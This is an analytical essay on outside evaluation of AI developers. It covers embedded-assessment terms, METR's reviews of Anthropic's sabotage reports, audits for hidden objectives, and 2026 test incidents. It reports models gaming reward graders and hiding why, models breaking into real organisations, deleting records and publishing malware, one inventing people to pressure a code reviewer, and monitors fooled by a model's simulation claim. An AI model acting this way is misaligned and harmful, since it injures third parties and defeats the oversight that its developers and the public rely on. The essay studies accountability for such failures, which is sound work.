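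SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and may get better terms afterwards. Anthropic can reasonably check whether a new partner keeps secrets before showing it more. But an evaluator that hopes for better terms has a reason not to annoy the company that sets them, and readers of its first reports will know that Anthropic approved them.

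OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A team of six from Apollo Research will test four claims, including that training did not encourage OpenAI's models to subvert their developer and that OpenAI could detect any reasoning behind such subversion. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

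The table compares these agreements with METR's at Anthropic. The redaction entries for METR and Goodfire at OpenAI give the standard practice OpenAI described to Reuters.

| | Anthropic: METR | OpenAI: Apollo Research | OpenAI: METR | OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI: Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risk level, incidents and practices | Whether models could work covertly against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and correcting models during training |
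| Duration | No end date announced | Four months | No length announced | Six weeks from early December; about eight more intended in 2027 | No length announced |
| Access | Close to an employee's, with listed exceptions | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
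| Who sets the questions | METR | Apollo and OpenAI agree the scope | METR, within the chosen run | Transluce and OpenAI agree the scope; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | Unclear; the work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
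| Can the evaluator disclose redactions? | Yes, and call them excessive, without revealing their content | Yes, and explain their effect | Major ones | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions | Major ones |
| Use of staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to a colleague | Approved staff; OpenAI must confirm what they say, or Apollo must establish it independently | None announced | Approved researchers can provide context | None announced |

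OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access does not amount to that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or commercial reasons. It also pointed out that a footnote in OpenAI's announcement described METR's task as narrower than the one METR had proposed. The newsletter thezvi welcomed the agreements as a start but noted that none of the four evaluators would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

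OpenAI's Lama Ahmad defended the access as deep and covering some of the company's most sensitive tools. The company also told NPR that embedded evaluation had no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not verified the company's claim that it had fixed the faults they found. The terms have improved since then, as Apollo and Transluce will at least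 be able to tell readers when something important is missing.

Transluce will also publish a list of the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do by qualifying their opinion on the accounts. If the list shows that OpenAI turned down a request for the test results behind a particular release, readers could give less weight to the company's claims about that release.

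METR's position at Anthropic seems closest to level 2 on the four-level scale. Its access is broad, as at level 3, but METR can't examine whatever it chooses. Transluce's six weeks are typical of level 1, although the safety documents and past transcripts it will read belong to level 2. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. A single six-week visit falls well short of that, and much of what Transluce learns about OpenAI's tests in December could be out of date by summer.

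### Talking to staff

The agreements differ most on conversations with employees, who often know things that no document records. Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule has some merit, since an employee may be mistaken or only partly informed.

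But it works badly for an employee who thinks the company is hiding something. OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees show evaluators their blind spots. She also complained that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and request statements about things they have learned informally.

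Employees will have read these terms knowing that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, about six weeks earlier. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. In the same post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor how agents think.

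Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, and he denied doing so. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he called the stated grounds a pretext and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing. Wang did not describe her own contact with evaluators as the reason, but warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

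OpenAI gives a quite different account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and also a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in their public letter. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations. It did not say what the breach was. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said OpenAI had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

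Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence, which OpenAI regards as a private employment matter. If the Journal's sources are correct, the two sides agree that contact with an outside evaluator was involved but disagree about whether it broke the rules. Other employees have to guess what they may share, and the safest choice is to say very little. Anthropic tells staff to share information freely with METR's embedded team apart from a few listed exceptions, which should make it easier to know what is allowed and less likely that someone breaks the rules by accident.

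### What a reader of METR's reviews can verify

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls such work "confirmation", because the assessor examines how a developer reached its conclusion. The Forum distinguishes this from a robustness assessment, in which the assessor applies its own methods. These reviews are useful for studying how far outside checking can go, because Anthropic publishes its argument and METR publishes an opinion on it.

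In the October 2025 review, METR examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotaging the company or its research in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's criticism of it and samples of test data. METR interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone inside the company had blown the whistle about the report. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR's assessment would rely on.

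METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument, particularly the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought a model might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing out any reasoning that a monitor could catch.

Readers can judge this disagreement for themselves from the two public documents. They can't check the answers to the checklist, because METR could publish only the questions, and they can't check what employees said in interviews. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine. METR explained that Anthropic had improved its report in response to some criticisms. A good review should lead to such improvements, but without the drafts, readers can't tell which problems Anthropic fixed and which METR agreed to drop.

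METR also judged Anthropic's redactions on their scope, whether the public reasons for them were sound, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether the missing details affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found them small, clearly marked and justified on balance. One important set of details concerned how much more computing Anthropic had effectively used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. After METR recommended summarising this, Anthropic disclosed that it had shared an estimate with METR but did not publish the estimate. METR (2026) again used four criteria in March, when it reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

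In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates AI research (METR, 2026). Part of that evidence was a survey of how people inside Anthropic used its models. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse and badly framed, and that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. Readers could assess much of this criticism themselves because Anthropic had published a summary of the survey.

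The May review would be hard to explain if METR simply told Anthropic what it wanted to hear. But the section METR reviewed also relied on private test suites and internal monitoring, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep them out of the report. METR had received some of the private evidence through other joint projects. A second reviewer given only the public report, or only the material supplied for the review, might therefore reach a different conclusion from METR even if neither made a mistake.

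METR wrote that the practices in its 2025 review would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. For instance, a developer could answer the checklist falsely, and METR would have few ways to find out. Near-employee access should help, because METR's embedded staff can compare managers' reports with what they see themselves. METR published two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October and November 2026.

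Readers also have to trust METR about redactions in its own reports. At the start of its *Frontier Risk Report* on four developers, METR states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. That is more useful than silence, since METR would have to lie for the statement to be false. But no outsider has compared the full and redacted versions of METR's reports for the public, as METR did with Anthropic's.

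### Corrections

Published corrections give outsiders a rare chance to see how wrong an evaluator's figures have been. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR reported a fix that lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would reduce a 15-hour time horizon to 12 hours. The corrected figures still showed rapid improvement overall, but someone using a single figure to decide whether a model had crossed a danger threshold might have decided wrongly.

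Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had to make a larger correction to FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems it developed. It published a revised set in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) after finding errors that affected 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Epoch had launched that tier in July 2025, so people had been quoting scores on a faulty test for almost a year. Epoch keeps most of the problems private so that models can't learn the answers in training, but this also prevented most outsiders from finding the errors.

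Both organisations deserve credit for publishing embarrassing news about their own work. An evaluator with no corrections may never have looked for mistakes. But the two organisations had revisited these measurements many times, on tests that they ran themselves and could go back to. An evaluator that judges a developer's safeguards adequate after six weeks of confidential access has much less opportunity to discover its own mistake, because the access ends and the developer has replaced the model by the time anyone doubts the judgement.

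### Testing the evaluators

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried something like Rahman's planted faults on an AI model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained the model to exploit mistakes in the automated graders that developers use in training. For example, the model learned that these graders supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. It also learned to hide why it did such things.

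Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing its hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data found it. The fourth team could only question the model and read its answers, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it.

The result fits the argument that deeper access makes evaluations better, but four teams are too few to prove it. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the team with the least access would still have had a one-in-four chance of being that team. A flaw that researchers create on purpose may also be easier to find than one that develops by accident, especially if the documents used to create it are in the training data.

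Regular trials would need more models. An evaluator that misses 26% of flaws still has about a 5% chance of finding ten out of ten (0.74¹⁰), so a perfect score on ten flawed models would not rule out a fairly high miss rate. With 50 flawed models, an evaluator that misses just 6% of flaws would have about the same chance of a perfect score. Some models should also have no planted flaw, because otherwise an evaluator could get a perfect score by always reporting a problem.

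A second team can check an evaluation of a real model, where nobody knows the right answer in advance, by repeating it, but the two teams may disagree by chance alone. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 3% of attempts, and each team makes 50 attempts. Each team has about a 22% chance of seeing no successes, so there is about a 34% chance that one team will report the ability and the other won't. If each made 200 attempts, they would disagree less than 1% of the time. Without the complete logs, which would show that both teams did the same work and got different results by chance, a reviewer might accuse one of them of incompetence.

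A confidential peer reviewer could examine the parts of an evaluation that a second team can't repeat, such as interviews and editorial decisions. The reviewer would need the interview notes, the drafts and the passages the developer removed. They could then publish a short opinion on whether the conclusions followed from the evidence and whether the redactions changed the report's meaning. METR's criteria for judging Anthropic's redactions would work equally well here.

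The closest thing to an outside check in the current agreements is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but it belongs to the organisation that Transluce is examining, and the published terms don't give it the job of judging whether Transluce did good work. Brundage and colleagues would give that job to an outside oversight body that could inspect the audit itself, but only for audits at level 3 and above.

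An outside reviewer would also need the evaluator's records to be preserved. During their summer exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood worked on company devices that never left the building. A developer that holds an evaluator's notes this way could lose or delete them after a dispute. The contract could require the parties to deposit an encrypted copy with a university or state institute when the work ends, and let the reviewer open it without asking the developer for permission again.

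Evaluators also increasingly leave records of analysis done by AI agents, which a reviewer would want to check. METR and Redwood had so much material to examine after the Hugging Face attack that they delegated much of the work to agents, which they described as having much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A reviewer could read in full a random sample of the transcripts the agents had marked as harmless. If 300 such transcripts contained nothing serious, the agents had probably overlooked serious problems in fewer than 1% of all those they marked as harmless.

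## Evaluations that caused incidents in 2026, and who answered for them

In the summer of 2026, AI evaluators had to explain mistakes that affected people outside the industry. During exercises with fictional targets, models under test broke into real organisations' systems or tried to deceive real people. OpenAI itself ran the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, but in several other cases an outside evaluator had built or run the test.

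The best-documented cases were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret data on an imitation of an organisation's network. Testers often switch off the safeguards that stop the public from using a model for hacking, so that they can measure everything it can do. Someone then has to make sure that the test environment contains the model.

### Tests built by Irregular

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during six of these runs. All six used environments from the same outside firm, Irregular. ComplexDiscovery describes Irregular as a Tel Aviv security-testing company, formerly called Pattern Labs, that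 also ran the environments in a Meta incident and a separate OpenAI incident.

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that neither company noticed at the time. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked and took data from a company with the same name as its fictional target. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model got into a third organisation's system but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

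Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have done more to check the connections beforehand, watch the tests as they ran, or read the records afterwards. It said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible approach to repairs, but outsiders still cannot tell from it which company had agreed to check the connections. If each assumed the other had done it, they made the same mistake as the Integrity Committee, which left peer reviewers to carry out a check on its investigators.

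Reading a sample of the records would probably not have caught the problem. A reviewer who picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of opening one of the six affected runs. A much quicker check would have been to try to reach the internet from each test machine before the tests began.

In September, Anthropic had to correct its account and disclose a fourth incident, from January, in another test built by the same firm (Anthropic, 2026). The first search had missed it, and staff found the records in August while gathering material for METR to investigate. The company then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which it had not mentioned in July.

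Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure, since the models seemed to believe that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It later reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way.

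This affects who should answer for the harm. An open connection is mainly the fault of whoever set up the environment or should have checked it, while a reckless model is mainly the developer's fault. But Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so the new explanation does not absolve Irregular of responsibility.

The public learned of Meta's incident from the press. On 6 August, the technology news site The Information reported that a Meta model had exploited a security flaw after Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access, and Meta confirmed this to Fortune (2026). In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, Meta said it had learned of the incident from Irregular and would publish a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

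### The British institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) caused an incident in testing that involved no contractor. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The institute had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's reviewer, who rejected the code. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

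The institute deliberately gave agents internet access this time so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It admitted that it had not reconsidered this decision quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had built real-time monitoring or instructed the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task.

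Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The difference suggests Anthropic shares some responsibility for what its model did. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

The first of these actions took place on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests. Neither the institute's incident report nor Anthropic's July post mentions any warning from Anthropic to the institute that week. A rule requiring evaluators to alert each other within a day of finding such a problem might have stopped the British test in time.

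### Who answered, and to whom

| | Anthropic's models, Irregular's environments | Meta's model, Irregular's environment | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designed and ran the test | Irregular built and operated the environments; Anthropic supplied the models and instructions | Irregular ran the test | The institute |
| Who discovered the problem, and when | Anthropic: three incidents on 24 July, the fourth in August | Irregular told Meta, by early August | The institute's security staff, 28 July |
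| Who told those harmed | Anthropic, from 27 July | Unclear | The institute, partly through the software platform GitHub |
| Who investigated | Anthropic and Irregular; METR by agreement with Anthropic | Meta | The institute; Anthropic separately; METR review planned |
| What they published | Anthropic's reports and one transcript | A short statement from Meta | The institute's incident report on 4 August, a technical report and a follow-up |
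| Consequence for the evaluator | Anthropic set new requirements for outside testers | Meta publicly blamed Irregular's error | The institute tightened its own rules |

None of these accounts mentions a fine, a suspension or a lost contract for the evaluator. Anthropic thanked Irregular and said it looked forward to more joint work on security. Anthropic did stop its cyber tests. At the end of the summer, ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company would restart them with new rules for outside testers. Partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These requirements are probably useful, but Anthropic set them itself and shared the blame for what happened.

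The AI Security Institute (AISI) published more about its own mistakes than any private evaluator did about these incidents. Its technical report runs to 35 pages, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In October, the institute described the security changes it had made and the work still to do. Later that month, it published a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did (AISI, 2026), alongside a separate analysis by the model's developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

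The institute answers to ministers and, through them, to Parliament, but it chose its own outside reviewer. In August, it said it intended to work with METR on an independent review and that they were still discussing the scope. This would be a form of peer review.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sent Anthropic questions on 10 August. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered most of his questions or released its logs. He asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network records. He gave the company until 15 September to reply.

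These are the right questions for deciding who was at fault, but he asked only the developer. Irregular could have told him directly what its staff had seen. A full committee could have subpoenaed both companies.

METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents could answer some of the same questions. Under an agreement announced in September, METR has eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and wide access to Anthropic's records. Employees may also share confidential information with it. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that this was a separate study of the company's AI research. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by that date.

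According to The Decoder, METR has argued that investigations like this should establish which models misbehaved, under what conditions and with what safeguards. To judge the evaluator as well, METR would need to know what Irregular had promised to check and what its staff saw. Anthropic describes the agreement as covering its own records and employees, but does not mention Irregular's.

### If an inspector general's office had done it

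Inspectors general sometimes test whether outsiders could break into their agency's network. If such a test spreads to a supplier's server and deletes records there, the supplier has two years to claim compensation from the agency under the Federal Tort Claims Act. If the agency refuses, or does not decide within six months, the supplier can sue the US government, and a judge decides whether the staff were negligent. The staff normally cannot be sued themselves.

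The government could defend itself by showing that the harm came from a policy choice, such as a decision to run the test over the open internet. Its defence would be weaker if someone had skipped a step that the office's written procedures required.

The money would normally come from a central government fund, so the inspector general's office might not pay anything. Congress, the Integrity Committee and whoever appointed the inspector general decide separately whether to punish the office. The supplier can still be compensated even if none of them acts.

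A company harmed by a private evaluator's test can also sue, but it first has to find out that it was harmed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. The company would then have to prove whose carelessness caused the damage, using evidence from the private records of both the evaluator and the developer. Even if the company won, a small evaluator might not have the money to pay. People harmed by the British institute's tests are in a better position because they can sue a government that can afford to compensate them.

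### Protection in return for disclosure

Opponents of tougher rules can point out that evaluators and developers have been quite open without them. Anthropic published its first report six days after finding the incidents, and the British institute took a week. Without these disclosures, some victims might never have known. But those delays are counted from when each organization found the problem. Anthropic's April incident went unnoticed for about three months and the January one for about seven, and the public learned of Meta's only when a journalist reported it.

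Severe penalties could still make evaluators less candid. Suppose an evaluator discovers an intrusion, and there is a 20% chance that someone else will find out about it if the evaluator stays silent. If the penalty is 1,000 however the intrusion comes to light, the evaluator faces a penalty of 1,000 if it discloses and 200 on average if it doesn't, so a purely self-interested evaluator would keep quiet.

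Unlimited liability could also stop useful tests. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 from a test that has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of damage. Its expected liability is $500,000, so it would turn the work down, or leave the safeguards on and learn less about what the model can do. The public could easily lose more from an untested model than it gained by avoiding the test's risk.

Conditional legal protection is a compromise in which an evaluator that takes agreed precautions and reports an incident quickly would escape punishment but still have to contribute to compensation. If disclosure in the first example cost 100 in compensation and concealment still carried a penalty of 1,000, disclosure would be cheaper than concealment, which costs 200 on average. If the chance of discovery were only 5%, concealment would cost just 50 on average, and the penalty would have to exceed 2,000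 to make disclosure cheaper.

Since the 1970s, American pilots who accidentally break a rule and report it to NASA within ten days have usually avoided a fine or licence suspension. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations do not qualify. NASA removes names from the reports, then shares them so other pilots can learn from the mistakes.

Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors who act in good faith, but this is harder when a test harms a third party. Although a developer can agree not to sue its evaluator, it cannot waive the rights of a company that never agreed to the test. The law could limit the evaluator's share of the compensation to what its insurance covers and make the developer pay the rest. With a limit of $5 million, the evaluator in the second example would have an expected liability of $50,000 and could afford to take the job. The developer would probably want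 to supervise the test more closely in return, so the law would have to stop it from using safety as an excuse to influence the findings.

The precautions should be specific enough for someone to check. Before a test, the evaluator and developer could agree in writing which systems the model may access, who will confirm that it cannot reach anything else, and who will watch the test and can stop it. An agreement that promised only "monitoring" would be too vague. Some new monitors that Anthropic tried, which read a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

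The reporting period should start when a competent evaluator would have noticed the problem. If it started only when the evaluator discovered the problem, an evaluator that never read its logs could wait for months and still qualify for protection. Under the earlier start, the British institute, which raised the alarm three days after the first unsanctioned action, would have a much stronger claim to protection than a tester whose model had been on the open internet since January.
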